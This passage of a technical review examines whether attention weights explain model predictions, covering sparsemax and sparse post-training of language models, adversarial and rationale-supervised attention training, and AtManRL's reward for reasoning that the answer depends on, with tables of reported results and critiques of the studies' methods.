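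Tutek and Šnajder acknowledge this weakness. For one sentence about people who like "difficult" films, all of their models predicted a negative label because of the word "difficult". They suggest that a one-layer LSTM may not capture even simple nuances of language, and they recommend repeating the analysis with more capable models and with texts in which people have marked the relevant words.

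## Sparse attention: whether fewer attended words mean a clearer explanation

The softmax gives every word some weight, so the heat map for a 179-word film review contains 179 weights, most of them tiny. Sparse attention makes many of the weights exactly zero, and researchers have often recommended it to make models easier to interpret. If only six words had any weight, a reader could take in the explanation at a glance. But the other 173 words may still have affected the output, because a zero weight removes only the hidden state at that position from the average, and the word there may have influenced the other hidden states. A short list of attended words can also be irrelevant to the output. Moradi and colleagues found that sharper weights did not make their translation systems depend more on attention.

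### How a weight becomes exactly zero

Martins and Astudillo (2016), in *From Softmax to Sparsemax*, replaced the softmax with a projection. Their function, sparsemax, takes the attention scores $e$ and returns the closest set of numbers that are valid weights:

$$\mathrm{sparsemax}(e) = \arg\min_{p}\ \lVert p - e \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad p_t \ge 0,\ \ \sum_t p_t = 1.$$

Sparsemax is easy to compute. It subtracts the same threshold $\kappa$ from every score and replaces negative results with zero, so $\alpha_t = \max(e_t - \kappa,\, 0)$, where $\kappa$ is the value that makes the weights sum to one.

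Suppose the words of "a dull film" have scores of 0.1, 1.0 and 0.6. Subtracting a threshold of 0.3 from each score gives "dull" a weight of 0.7 and "film" a weight of 0.3. The result for "a" is negative, so its weight is set to zero.

| Word | Score | Softmax | Sparsemax | Sparsegen, $\lambda = 0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.1 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| dull | 1.0 | 0.48 | 0.70 | 0.90 |
| film | 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

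The last column uses sparsegen, a version of sparsemax with adjustable sparsity from *On Controllable Sparse Alternatives to Softmax* (Laha, Chemmengath and colleagues, 2018). In its simplest form, it divides the scores by $1 - \lambda$ before applying sparsemax. Setting $\lambda$ to 0 gives ordinary sparsemax, values close to 1 put all the weight on the highest score, and large negative values make the weights nearly equal.

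A zero weight guarantees that the hidden state at that position adds nothing to the context vector, but a nonzero weight doesn't guarantee that the word affects the output. In the earlier version of this example, the output layer mapped the hidden state at "film" to zero, so "film" would still be among the attended words but contribute nothing to the output.

Martins and Astudillo tested sparsemax on the inference dataset SNLI. Accuracy was 82.20%, compared with 82.08% for softmax and 80.99% without attention. They described sparsemax's selection of words as more interpretable and gave four sentence pairs as examples. In one pair, the first sentence describes a girl in a pink coat playing with a yellow toy golf club, and the second has a girl in a blue jacket. Only "a pink coat" and "yellow" received nonzero weights. This list is short and mostly sensible, but it shows only that the explanation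 is plausible, because they did not check whether the other words had mattered.

### Sparse weights and the words behind them

Meister and colleagues made that check in 2021. They trained a bidirectional LSTM with additive attention and a two-layer transformer with one dot-product attention head per layer to classify film reviews from IMDb and SST and posts from 20 Newsgroups. They used sparsegen to vary the sparsity of the attention weights. The baseline models reached accuracies between 0.79 and 0.91, but they did not report how accuracy changed as the weights became sparser.

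They began by checking how closely each hidden state was tied to a single word. For this, they measured how strongly each word's embedding $x_i$ affects the length of a hidden state $h_p$, scaled the results to sum to one, and computed their entropy:

$$g_p(x_i) = \frac{\big\lVert \partial \lVert h_p \rVert / \partial x_i \big\rVert}{\sum_k \big\lVert \partial \lVert h_p \rVert / \partial x_k \big\rVert}, \qquad \tilde H_p = -\frac{1}{\ln n} \sum_i g_p(x_i) \ln g_p(x_i).$$

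Here $n$ is the number of words. The entropy is 0 if a single word has all the influence on the hidden state and 1 if every word has the same influence.

| Model | IMDb | 20 Newsgroups | SST |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, softmax | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LSTM, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| Transformer, softmax | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.73 |
| Transformer, sparsemax | 0.72 | 0.46 | 0.63 |

These values are high. In a 19-word SST sentence, an entropy of 0.93 is equivalent to about 15 words having equal influence. In a 179-word IMDb review, an entropy of 0.71 is equivalent to about 40.

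A hidden state's own word can have the most influence on it even when entropy is high. If that word had 40% of the influence and 18 others shared the rest equally, the entropy would still be 0.82. But treating the state as standing for its own word would ignore the other 60%.

In this table, the entropy was lower with sparsemax in five of the six comparisons, though mostly by less than it varied from case to case. This does not support Meister and colleagues' suggestion that sparse attention may encourage the encoder to mix words even more.

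Next, they tested whether sparse attention at least made the prediction depend on fewer words. They computed the entropy of the words' gradient-based importance for the output, and it stayed high in every model. How it changed with sparsity is unclear. They write that the entropy rose as the weights became sparser, but the correlations they report between $\lambda$ and the entropy are all negative, from −0.41 to −0.94. Since a larger $\lambda$ means sparser weights, negative correlations would mean that the entropy fell. Either the text or the sign is wrong, so this experiment shows only that many words kept some influence.

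### Why sparser weights agreed less with word importance

In the last experiment, Meister and colleagues compared the attention weights with the importance of the words and of the hidden states. The table gives the mean Kendall's τ between attention and gradient importance.

| Model and dataset | Words, softmax | Words, sparsemax | Hidden states, softmax | Hidden states, sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
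| LSTM, IMDb | 0.36 | 0.31 | 0.77 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, 20 Newsgroups | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| LSTM, SST | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| Transformer, IMDb | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Transformer, 20 Newsgroups | 0.54 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| Transformer, SST | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

On IMDb, agreement with word importance declined as they raised $\lambda$, which surprised them. The pattern is less clear across all three datasets. If we also count the leave-one-out scores, agreement fell from softmax to sparsemax in seven of the twelve comparisons and rose in five.

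They attribute this to the encoder adapting. When they moved the attention of a trained LSTM elsewhere and kept its other parameters fixed, accuracy on IMDb fell from 0.90 to 0.76. When they trained a new model in the same way as Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversaries, its attention was just as far from the original model's, but accuracy stayed at 0.90, presumably because its encoder had moved the evidence too. Pressure towards sparse weights could have a similar effect, since the encoder may learn to gather evidence from the whole text into the few hidden states that it can pass on.

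The way Kendall's τ handles ties may explain part of the decline too. Meister and colleagues use a version called τ-b:

$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{U_1 U_2}},$$

where $C$ and $D$ are the numbers of pairs that the two measures rank in the same and in opposite order, and $U_1$ and $U_2$ are the numbers of pairs that each measure does not tie. Suppose that ten of the 179 words in a review have any weight. Attention then ties all pairs among the other 169, leaving 1,735 untied pairs out of 15,931. Gradient importance normally ties none. Even if attention had found the ten most important words and put them in the right order, τ-b would be only $1735/\sqrt{1735 \times 15931}$, or 0.33. That ceiling drops as the weights become sparser, so some decline on IMDb was likely whatever the encoder did.

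The same arithmetic inflates the results for hidden states. If the classifier uses the hidden states only through sparse attention, a state with zero weight also has zero importance, so both measures tie the same pairs. If ten of 179 states had nonzero weights, τ-b would be about 0.97 even if attention ranked those ten in random order. The near-perfect figures for the LSTM therefore confirm that the unweighted states did not matter, but they are little evidence that attention ranked the others correctly. For the transformer, agreement between attention and the leave-one-out importance of hidden states never exceeded 0.25.

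The correlations are thus weaker evidence against sparse attention than they appear. They are no evidence in its favour either, and Meister and colleagues conclude that, without concrete reasons, nobody should believe sparse attention makes models more interpretable. They mention one contrary result, from 2020, in which Treviso and Martins found that sparsity made their attention-based explanations more useful. A more direct test would be to delete every word with zero weight and check whether the prediction changes. If it usually did, the short list of attended words would be leaving out words that the model needed.

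*Sparse Token Routing in Efficient Transformers* (2026) reports that a sparse gate that scores individual tokens scored slightly higher for faithfulness than BERT's last-layer attention (0.328 versus 0.294). But the gate belongs to a different model, so the difference may not come from sparsity.

### Closing links inside a language model

In a large transformer, nearly every token attends to every earlier token in every head of every layer. In *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned existing language models to remove almost all of these links while keeping their predictions about as good. They wanted to make the computation easier to trace, not to list the important words of a text.

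The technique comes from *SPARTAN* (Lei, Schölkopf and Posner, 2024), which used it in a world model, a network that predicts how the objects in a scene will move. The researchers argued that ordinary attention is a poor guide to which objects affect one another. The model has to give the true cause some weight, but it can give an irrelevant object more, so no cut-off reliably separates the two. They therefore penalized each link so that the model would keep only those needed for its predictions.

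Draye and colleagues add a gate to each link. For tokens $i$ and $j$, the model draws a 0 or a 1 at random, with a probability that depends on the query $q_i$ and the key $k_j$, and multiplies the ordinary attention weight $\alpha_{ij}$ by the result:

$$A_{ij} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}\big(\sigma(q_i^\top k_j)\big), \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_j A_{ij}\,\alpha_{ij}\,v_j.$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector of token $j$. If the gate is closed, $A_{ij}$ is 0 and the vector is blocked. A random draw has no useful gradient, so training uses a smooth approximation. The rest of the attention calculation stays the same, so fine-tuning can start from the original model's parameters.

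The gated weights don't have to sum to one, so a head with nothing to contribute at some position can close all its gates there. An ordinary head has to put its weight somewhere, often on the first token of the text. In the sparse version of GPT-2, this pattern was mostly confined to the first three layers and had practically disappeared by the sixth, so the new heat maps show fewer meaningless weights.

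A token behind a closed gate can still change the other tokens' weights, because the softmax adds up the scores of all tokens before the gates apply.

The second component is a penalty on the expected number of open links, $\sum_{i,j} \sigma(q_i^\top k_j)$. A link with a query-key product of 3 is open 95% of the time and adds 0.95 to the penalty, while one with a product of −3 adds 0.05. A similar penalty on softmax weights would make them small but not zero, so information could still pass through those links.

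Too strong a penalty would close every link and ruin the model, and the right strength is hard to guess. Draye and colleagues therefore set a limit on the prediction loss instead:

$$\min_\theta \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{CE} \le L^*,$$

where $\theta$ are the model's parameters, $|A_l|$ is the number of open links in layer $l$, $\mathrm{CE}$ is the usual loss for predicting the next token, and $L^*$ is the highest loss they will accept. In practice, they alternate between two updates of

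$$\max_{\mu > 0}\ \min_\theta \left[\, \sum_l \mathbb{E}\,|A_l| + \mu\,(\mathrm{CE} - L^*) \right].$$

When the loss is below the limit, $\mu$ falls and training concentrates on closing links, but if the loss goes above the limit, $\mu$ rises and prediction takes priority. In one run, the loss jumped after about 100,000 steps, and the pressure to close links eased automatically until the model recovered. Draye and colleagues also found that training was more stable with an extra term that kept the new model's predictions close to the original's.

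| | GPT-2 | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 124 million | 7 billion |
| Length of training texts, in tokens | 64 | 512 |
| Original loss | 3.48 | 2.25 |
| Loss limit | 3.50 | 2.29 |
| Links kept | 0.22% | 0.44% |
| Training time on one GPU | 7 days | 14 days |

Both models finished within 0.01 of their loss limits, which are slightly above the original losses, so the method slightly reduces accuracy. For OLMo, a rise of 0.04 means the model assigns the correct next token about 4% less probability on average. If GPT-2 can link each token to itself and to every earlier one, a 64-token text has 2,080 possible links per head, and the sparse model keeps about five of them.

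Draye and colleagues report that the sparse OLMo largely kept its scores on various standard benchmarks. They also fine-tuned sparse and ordinary versions of Llama 3.2 1B on texts of up to 8,192 tokens and tested whether the models could retrieve a detail from a long text. The sparse model scored 0.919 and 0.922 on two of these tests, compared with 0.918 and 0.925 for the ordinary one. They call this preliminary. All the models are small by current standards.

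### Smaller circuits

A circuit is a set of components that carries out a task. To find one, Draye and colleagues used pairs of prompts, one original and one altered. In one task, the model has to complete "The demonstrations lasted from the year 1363 to 13" with a number above 63. The altered prompt replaces 1363 with 1301. They ran the model on the original prompt, replaced one component's output with its output on the altered prompt, and recorded how much the model's preference for a correct answer dropped. They ranked all components by this drop, kept the top ones, froze the rest, and counted how many were enough to retain 90% of the model's preference.

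The sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads to continue a repeated string of letters, while the original needed 61. On the other tasks, the sparse models' circuits had 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer links. These tasks included working out who received a gift in a sentence about two people and, for OLMo, completing the documentation of a short program.

Some reduction in links was expected, since the sparse models had lost more than 99% of their links before the search began. The number of heads is better evidence that the computation became simpler, because the method removes links but no heads. The reduction in heads is much smaller, and at the low end of 1.4 it would hardly make a circuit easier to understand.

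They also traced how individual features influence one another. A feature is a pattern in the model's internal vectors that responds to something recognisable, such as words for large sizes. For each connection between two features, they counted the attention heads and token pairs needed to account for 90% of the effect. The sparse GPT-2 needed 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer token pairs than the original. The calculation took minutes instead of hours, because a closed link has no effect to compute.

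These circuits describe the sparse model. When Draye and colleagues compared the most important heads of the two GPT-2 models on two tasks, only 40% to 50% were the same. Within matching heads, 5% to 10% of the sparse model's links were among the original's strongest, compared with 2% to 5% for heads paired at random. The researchers regard these differences as a natural result of training meant to reorganise the computation. The differences also mean that a sparse copy cannot explain a particular mistake of the original, a limitation it shares with the fine-tuned translation systems.

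### Whether the two results conflict

Meister and colleagues tested whether sparse weights identify the important words, while Draye and colleagues tested whether the paths through a model become few enough to trace, so they can both be right. Even in Meister and colleagues' 2021 study, a zero weight gave reliable information about a hidden state in the LSTM, but the inference from hidden states to words failed.

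The two methods also make different parts of the model sparse. In the LSTM, the sparse function acted only on the final average, so the encoder could mix words as freely as before. In the language models, tokens exchange information through attention, so closing links restricts this mixing.

An example from Draye and colleagues shows that sparse attention can still hide a word that matters. Given the prompt "The opposite of 'large' is", the sparse GPT-2 answers "small". Five heads carry most of the influence from "large" to the answer, compared with more than forty in the original model. These five attend almost exclusively to the position of "large". But features for "opposite" helped to determine the key vector at that position, so information about "opposite" must already have arrived there. Someone who looked only at those five heads would see "large" highlighted but miss "opposite",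 and would have to follow the links in earlier layers as well to find it.

Lei and colleagues had a way to do this. They counted the paths between two tokens across all layers:

$$\bar A = (A^{L} + I) \cdots (A^{2} + I)(A^{1} + I).$$

The matrix $A^l$ holds the open links in layer $l$, and the identity matrix $I$ represents the part of each token's vector that bypasses attention. If "opposite" links to "large" in one layer and "large" links to the last token in a later layer, $\bar A$ contains a path from "opposite" to the answer. Their training penalised these paths, whereas the penalty for language models counts each layer's links separately.

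Lei and colleagues could also check their result against the truth in simulated scenes, where the simulator determines which objects affect one another. In a version of the game Pong, the learned network of influences differed from the true one by 1.5 links on average, compared with 6.4 for an ordinary transformer with the most favourable cut-off. The sparse model's prediction error was also slightly lower, at 8.60 compared with 8.83. This is good evidence that sparse attention can identify the inputs that matter, although each input was a separate object and the sparse model counted indirect influence. On recordings of real traffic, the sparse model again came closer to the reference, but the reference was people's opinion of which vehicles mattered.

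For language models, the corresponding test would compare the paths from each word with the effect of deleting that word. Draye and colleagues do not report such a test, so their results support a claim about tracing computation but do not establish whether the paths show which words are important.

Few links do not guarantee a simple explanation either, because complexity can move to a part of the model that training does not restrict. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe an example in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey Draye co-wrote. The activation function SoLU made neurons compete so that a few would dominate and each would be easier to interpret. But the weaker neurons still carried mixtures of features at low strength, which a later normalisation step could amplify. Similarly, in a transformer with sparse attention, the layers between the attention steps remain dense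 and could do more of the computation.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes models in which most of the learned parameters are zero, and finds circuits about 16 times smaller than in dense models with a similar loss. According to Barez and colleagues, making such models sparser generally lowers their performance, and it is hard to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) aims for explanations that a program can check automatically. Sparsemax alone does not make this possible because the model still multiplies queries by keys, so some heads follow fixed rules about tokens and positions instead.

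Draye and colleagues warn against treating sparse circuits as "complete explanations of model behaviour", and they recommend checking performance and interpretability alongside sparsity. Their circuits reproduce 90% of a model's preference for the right answer on short prompts with a known structure. The remaining 10% may include what the model does in unusual cases. Barez and colleagues estimate that circuits typically account for 60% to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and note that a circuit is rarely small, necessary and sufficient all at once.

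## Training attention for accuracy and explanation together

Most of the researchers discussed so far wanted to make attention weights more informative while keeping accuracy. Moradi and colleagues also got better translations, but as a by-product. Others, including the groups that trained translation attention on word alignments in 2016, want the same training to improve both the predictions and the weights. Higher accuracy after such training does not by itself show that the weights have become more faithful.

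### Training against the worst change in the scores

In *Attention Meets Perturbations*, Kitada and Iyatomi (2021) start from Jain and Wallace's experiments and treat the instability of attention as a weakness that training can fix. They borrow adversarial training from image recognition, where researchers add a small harmful change to each training image so that the model learns to withstand it. Kitada and Iyatomi add the change to the attention scores, just before the softmax turns them into weights.

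The worst change of a given length is the one that raises the loss the most. Finding it exactly would take too long, so they approximate it with a single gradient:

$$r = \epsilon\,\frac{g}{\lVert g \rVert}, \qquad g = \nabla_e\, L(e, y).$$

Here $e$ holds the attention scores, $y$ is the correct answer, and $L$ is the ordinary loss, $-\log p(y \mid x)$. The gradient $g$ points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and $\epsilon$ sets the length of the change. At each step, training computes $r$ for the current model and then lowers the loss with and without the change:

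$$\text{loss} = L(e, y) + \lambda\, L(e + r, y).$$

Kitada and Iyatomi set $\lambda$ to 1. In the first toy example, the model gave the correct negative label for "a dull film" a probability of 0.78. With $\epsilon = 1$, the worst change looks like this:

| Word | Score | Change $r$ | New score | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | +0.32 | 0.32 | 0.090 | 0.152 |
| dull | 2 | −0.81 | 1.19 | 0.665 | 0.361 |
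| film | 1 | +0.49 | 1.49 | 0.245 | 0.487 |

The change takes attention away from "dull", and the probability of a negative label falls to 0.64. Training then adjusts the model so that it still predicts the negative label after such a change.

The model can achieve this in at least two ways. It can widen the gap between the scores, so that a change of length $\epsilon$ hardly changes the weights. That would give sharper heat maps, which fits Kitada and Iyatomi's finding that attention concentrated on a few words. It can also make the hidden states at "a" and "film" support the negative label, so that the weights matter less. Tutek and Šnajder found this problem in ordinary LSTMs, and Moradi and colleagues trained their translation systems to make the weights matter more. An erasure or permutation test would help to tell which happened, but Kitada and Iyatomi did not run one.

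They also propose a variant, Attention iAT, which is meant to bring out the differences between words. It builds the change at each position from the differences between that word's score and all the others:

$$r_t = w_t^\top \frac{d_t}{\lVert d_t \rVert}, \qquad d_t = (e_t - e_1,\, \ldots,\, e_t - e_n).$$

The variant searches for the most harmful $w$ of length at most $\epsilon$. Because $r_t$ is a single number, a $w_t$ of length $|r_t|$ can produce it whatever the differences between the scores are, unless all the scores are equal. The variant can therefore reach exactly the same changes as the first method, including the same worst one, although by their account dividing by the length of $d_t$ amplifies small differences. If the variant does better in practice, the reason must be something the formulas don't specify, such as whether training also adjusts the scores through $d_t$, or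 else tuning or chance.

### Random noise also raised accuracy

Kitada and Iyatomi ran experiments on ten datasets with the same kind of bidirectional LSTM as Jain and Wallace. The table gives F1 or accuracy in percent for seven of these datasets, with the Pearson correlation between attention and gradient importance in brackets.

| Dataset | Ordinary | Random noise | Attention AT | Attention iAT |
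|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 79.3 (0.65) | 81.9 (0.53) | 81.7 (0.85) | 82.2 (0.88) |
| IMDb | 88.8 (0.79) | 89.8 (0.63) | 90.0 (0.82) | 90.2 (0.86) |
| 20 Newsgroups | 95.1 (0.89) | 96.1 (0.88) | 96.7 (0.87) | 96.6 (0.90) |
| CNN question answering | 65.0 (0.77) | 65.8 (0.61) | 65.9 (0.77) | 66.2 (0.78) |
| bAbI 2 | 45.1 (0.46) | 80.6 (0.58) | 82.3 (0.63) | 85.4 (0.71) |
| SNLI inference | 78.6 (0.76) | 79.2 (0.57) | 79.2 (0.79) | 79.3 (0.82) |
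| MultiNLI inference | 60.3 (0.54) | 61.0 (0.55) | 61.2 (0.63) | 61.3 (0.67) |

Attention iAT had the highest correlation on all ten datasets and the best predictions on nine. It improved on the ordinary model by 0.1 to 5.1 points, apart from a much larger gain on bAbI 2.

A model can become more accurate while its attention weights agree less with gradients, the other measure of importance. Adding random noise to the attention scores during training raised performance on all ten datasets, and each time gave at least about two thirds of the gain from Attention iAT. But agreement with gradients fell on eight of the datasets, from 0.76 to 0.57 on SNLI, for example.

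Kitada and Iyatomi think noise smooths the gradients around the training examples, which lowers the correlation between the gradients and the attention weights. If so, training changed the gradients as well as the weights, and the rise in correlation under adversarial training may also reflect changed gradients rather than better attention weights.

Their follow-up, *Making Attention Mechanisms More Robust and Interpretable with Virtual Adversarial Training* (2021), removes the need for labels. The worst change is now the one that moves the prediction furthest from what it was, whether or not it was right:

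$$r = \arg\max_{\lVert r \rVert \le \epsilon}\ \mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot \mid e)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid e + r)\big).$$

This lets the model also train on unlabelled text. For film reviews and news articles, the unlabelled sentences came from a large public collection. With 150,000 of them, F1 on IMDb rose from 88.8 to 92.6 and the correlation with gradients rose from 0.79 to 0.88.

Most of the improvement in accuracy seems to come from the unlabelled text. A model that used the same sentences but applied the harmful changes to the word embeddings reached 92.3 on IMDb. On SST the two approaches also had nearly the same F1, 83.1 for embeddings and 83.2 for attention, but their correlations with gradients were 0.78 and 0.90. Choosing unlabelled sentences that resembled the SST training data raised the correlation from 0.90 to 0.94 but F1 by only 0.04 points, so accuracy was again a poor guide to agreement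 with gradients.

It is unclear how much the correlation improved on SST. Both studies report an F1 of 79.27 for the ordinary model, but the first gives its correlation as 0.652 and the second as 0.852. One of these correlations is probably a copying error. The gain is 0.25 if 0.652 is correct, or 0.05 if 0.852 is.

Kitada and Iyatomi also compared the attention weights with words that people had marked in film reviews. They measured the agreement by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 when every marked word ranks above every unmarked one. The area rose from 0.33 to 0.42, although the model had never trained on the marked words. A BERT system that had trained on them scored 0.50.

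### Teaching attention to match human reasons

A more direct way to get weights that people agree with is to penalise the model when they disagree. Eilertsen, Bjørgfinsdóttir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection*, do this for BERT and call the method Supervised Rational Attention (SRA). Their data consist of social media posts in which annotators marked the words that justified the label. Leaving out some details about padding, the training loss is

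$$\text{loss} = -\log p(y \mid x) + \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} (\alpha_t - m_t)^2,$$

where $m_t$ is 1 if at least half of the annotators marked word $t$, and 0 otherwise. They set $\lambda$ to 10. The weights sum to one, so they cannot all reach 1 when people marked several words. With four marked words, the penalty is lowest when each has a weight of 0.25.

The penalty applies to only one attention head, in the ninth of BERT's twelve layers, and within that head only to the weights from the marker at the start of the text. The classifier uses this marker's final vector. The penalty also applies only to posts labeled "offensive" or "hate speech", since normal posts have no words to mark.

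The table shows results on 20,148 English posts, a tenth of which served as the test set. Masked rationale prediction is an earlier method in which BERT first learns to fill in hidden parts of the human rationales.

| Measure | Ordinary BERT | Masked rationale prediction | SRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.690 | 0.704 | 0.696 |
| Macro F1 | 0.674 | 0.699 | 0.682 |
| Overlap with human rationales | 0.130 | 0.141 | 0.539 |
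| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.778 | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | 0.447 | 0.479 | 0.417 |
| Sufficiency (lower is better) | 0.057 | 0.067 | −0.013 |

Accuracy barely changed. When Eilertsen and colleagues varied $\lambda$ from 0 to 100, macro F1 moved between 0.67 and 0.69 without a clear trend.

SRA's overlap score, a measure of plausibility, was four times as high as ordinary BERT's. This score counts a match when the highlighted words and the human rationale share more than half of their combined words. People had marked about 94% of the words that SRA highlighted. However, SRA's area under the precision-recall curve, which doesn't depend on a cut-off, was slightly lower than ordinary BERT's. So SRA is much better at picking out a set of words that people would accept, but apparently no better at ranking all the words.

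The evidence on faithfulness conflicts. Comprehensiveness was lower, meaning that removing the highlighted words changed the prediction slightly less than in ordinary BERT. Sufficiency improved, meaning that the highlighted words alone supported the prediction better. The abstract describes the explanations as more faithful, but only the sufficiency result supports this. Both figures for ordinary BERT come from earlier research, and Eilertsen and colleagues do not report either measure for their own model without the penalty.

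The Portuguese results, from 7,000 Instagram comments, follow the same pattern. Macro F1 was 0.903 without the penalty and 0.910 with it, and overlap with the human rationales rose from 0 to 0.72. Comprehensiveness was 0.45 with SRA, compared with 0.91 for the same pretrained model without SRA when the explanations came from LIME, a method that estimates each word's importance from predictions on altered copies of the text. SRA again scored better on sufficiency.

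### A head that displays the right words

SRA can easily satisfy the penalty without changing how it classifies posts. BERT has 144 heads, and one of them can learn to highlight the words that people would mark while the others still supply the evidence for the label. Eilertsen and colleagues tried each of the twelve heads in their chosen layer. All of them learned to match the rationales about equally well, and macro F1 stayed between 0.665 and 0.685. They regard this as robustness, but the same results would be expected if the rest of the network can do without whichever head they train. Switching that head off and checking whether the predictions change would show whether the network depends on it.

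Two of their examples suggest that the head shows human reasons rather than the model's. In a friendly post, the writer uses a reclaimed slur as a term of affection. The head put 99% of its weight on the slur, yet the model correctly labelled the post as normal. The slur seems an unlikely reason for that label. Another post compares refugees to rabid foxes, and the annotators called it hate speech. SRA's attention moved to the words they had marked, which supported that label, but the model still gave "offensive" a probability of 60% and "hate speech" only 39%.

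SRA's penalty pushes attention towards the reason people gave, whether or not the model used it. This could make a biased classifier look better than it is, which is the risk behind Jacovi and Goldberg's objection to gold labels.

Eilertsen and colleagues also measured fairness. SRA did worse than ordinary BERT (0.714 against 0.762) on a score for how well a model separates toxic posts from normal ones among posts that mention an identity group. It did better (0.835 against 0.757) on a score that is low when a model misses toxic posts about such groups. The researchers interpret this as a trade-off that comes with training on rationales. But the two scores were already 0.717 and 0.817 with $\lambda$ at 0, so most of the difference from the published BERT must have come from some other part of the set-up.

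For Portuguese, they again describe fairness as stable, but the figures they quote match the English ones. In their Portuguese results, the first score fell from 0.92 with the weakest penalty to 0.87 at $\lambda = 20$.

They add that SRA's true accuracy may be higher than it appears. Two reviewers examined posts that SRA had apparently misclassified and judged 335 of the labels questionable. Removing those posts raised macro F1 from 0.68 to 0.80. However, the reviewers looked only at apparent errors, so removing any of those posts was bound to raise the score.

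### Accuracy gains from attention to the wrong places

In *BERT, are you paying attention?*, Herrewijnen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) found that pulling BERT's attention towards randomly chosen words often improved accuracy about as much as training it on human rationales. So when training on rationales does raise accuracy, the reason may not be that the model has learned to use the right words. A penalty on attention can evidently help as a general restraint on the model, whatever words it favours, much as random noise helped the LSTMs.

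*Visual Grounding Methods for VQA are Working for the Wrong Reasons!* (2020) had found something similar in models that answer questions about pictures. It examined two methods that train a model to rely on the image regions people consider relevant. When the researchers reversed the human importance scores, so that training favoured the irrelevant regions, accuracy stayed within 0.3% of the original results.

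The choice of words sometimes matters. Herrewijnen and colleagues found that human rationales worked better than random words at making BERT less sensitive to strong spurious correlations, which are patterns in the training data that predict the label by accident. This is better evidence than an accuracy gain because it concerns what the model responds to. But it doesn't show that someone could spot a spurious pattern by reading the attention weights.

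*GazeAct* (2026) also reports an advantage for real human data, in robots. The researchers recorded where people looked while operating a robot remotely, then trained the robot's attention to follow their gaze. Artificial gaze targets, such as the centre of the image, improved some tasks, but real gaze gave the highest success rate on every task, so the content of the supervision mattered. The higher success rate suggests that the robot learned to use better visual information, but not that its attention map would explain a failure such as dropping a cup.

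### Rewarding reasoning that the answer depends on

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, but the answer may depend on it very little. Höth, Kersting and colleagues (2026), in *AtManRL*, use attention to find out which parts of the reasoning matter and reward the model for writing more of them. For each attempt at a question, they add a mask to the attention scores of the reasoning tokens. The mask starts out negative everywhere, which suppresses attention to the reasoning. They then keep the model fixed and adjust the mask over 200 gradient steps until the answer becomes likely again. Where the mask has moved back towards zero, the answer needed that token. The average of the mask becomes a reward, which they add to the reward for a correct answer during reinforcement learning. (As printed, the formula gives a higher reward when tokens stay suppressed, the opposite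 of what they describe, so it probably has a reversed sign.)

The first version of the study trained Llama 3.2 3B, a small language model, and compared it with a copy rewarded only for correct answers. A question counted as solved if at least one of four attempts was right.

| Questions | Solved, ordinary reward | Solved, AtManRL | Reasoning tokens, ordinary reward | Reasoning tokens, AtManRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
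| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 90.0% | 89.6% | 187 | 104 |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 78.5% | 78.6% | 240 | 130 |

Accuracy stayed level while the reasoning became about 45% shorter. In mathematics, the reasoning contained a larger share of numbers and symbols and a smaller share of common filler words. But a simple length penalty might have had much the same effect, and Höth and colleagues had not yet measured faithfulness. They describe influence on the answer as necessary but not sufficient for faithful reasoning. They also worry that the reward could discourage phrases like "wait, let me rethink", which can help a model correct a mistake. *Saliency-R1* (2026) describes a related reward for models that reason about images, based on how visual information reaches the answer through the reasoning.

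In a revised version of the AtManRL study, Höth and colleagues address the question of length by training three other small models and comparing them with models under length penalties of varying strength. At similar lengths, accuracy was about the same. With AtManRL, inserting a mistake into the reasoning changed the answer more often, by about 4 percentage points. The models also acknowledged a planted hint more often, by 5.7 to 7.7 points, which Höth and colleagues count as a gain in faithfulness. The inserted mistakes are better evidence because that test changes the reasoning and records the effect on the answer, whereas Jia and colleagues' results cast doubt on acknowledged hints as a measure.

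## Computing importance from attention without retraining

A developer who needs to explain an existing model cannot use the training methods covered so far. Bastings and Filippova argued in 2020 that this developer should use saliency methods, such as gradients and leave-one-out, instead of attention. They find it "impossible to make an argument in favor of using attention" if the goal is to find out which input words mattered.

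One argument for attention is that it avoids the backward pass that gradients need, though Bastings and Filippova consider that extra computation small. Mihaila (2026), in *Learning to Explain*, timed both kinds of method on BERT. Raw attention explained 19.2 texts per second, methods that run a backward pass explained between 2.5 and 7.2, and integrated gradients, which needs many passes, explained 0.2. The difference could matter when explaining every output of a busy system, but it hardly matters to a developer investigating a single error.

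Saliency methods also have problems. Bastings and Filippova concede that some are unreliable, and that a list of word scores explains a deep network only in a very narrow sense. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, cite a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. They argue that every method depends on choices that users rarely see, such as what counts as the absence of a word. These problems weaken the case for simply switching to a purpose-built method, but they don't make attention any better at showing which inputs matter.

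Bastings and Filippova accept one reason to study attention, which is interest in the mechanism itself. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* describes tests that removed BERT's 144 heads one at a time. Most contributed little, and the heads with the highest average weights were not always the important ones. These results are useful for understanding BERT, but they don't show which word decided a particular prediction.

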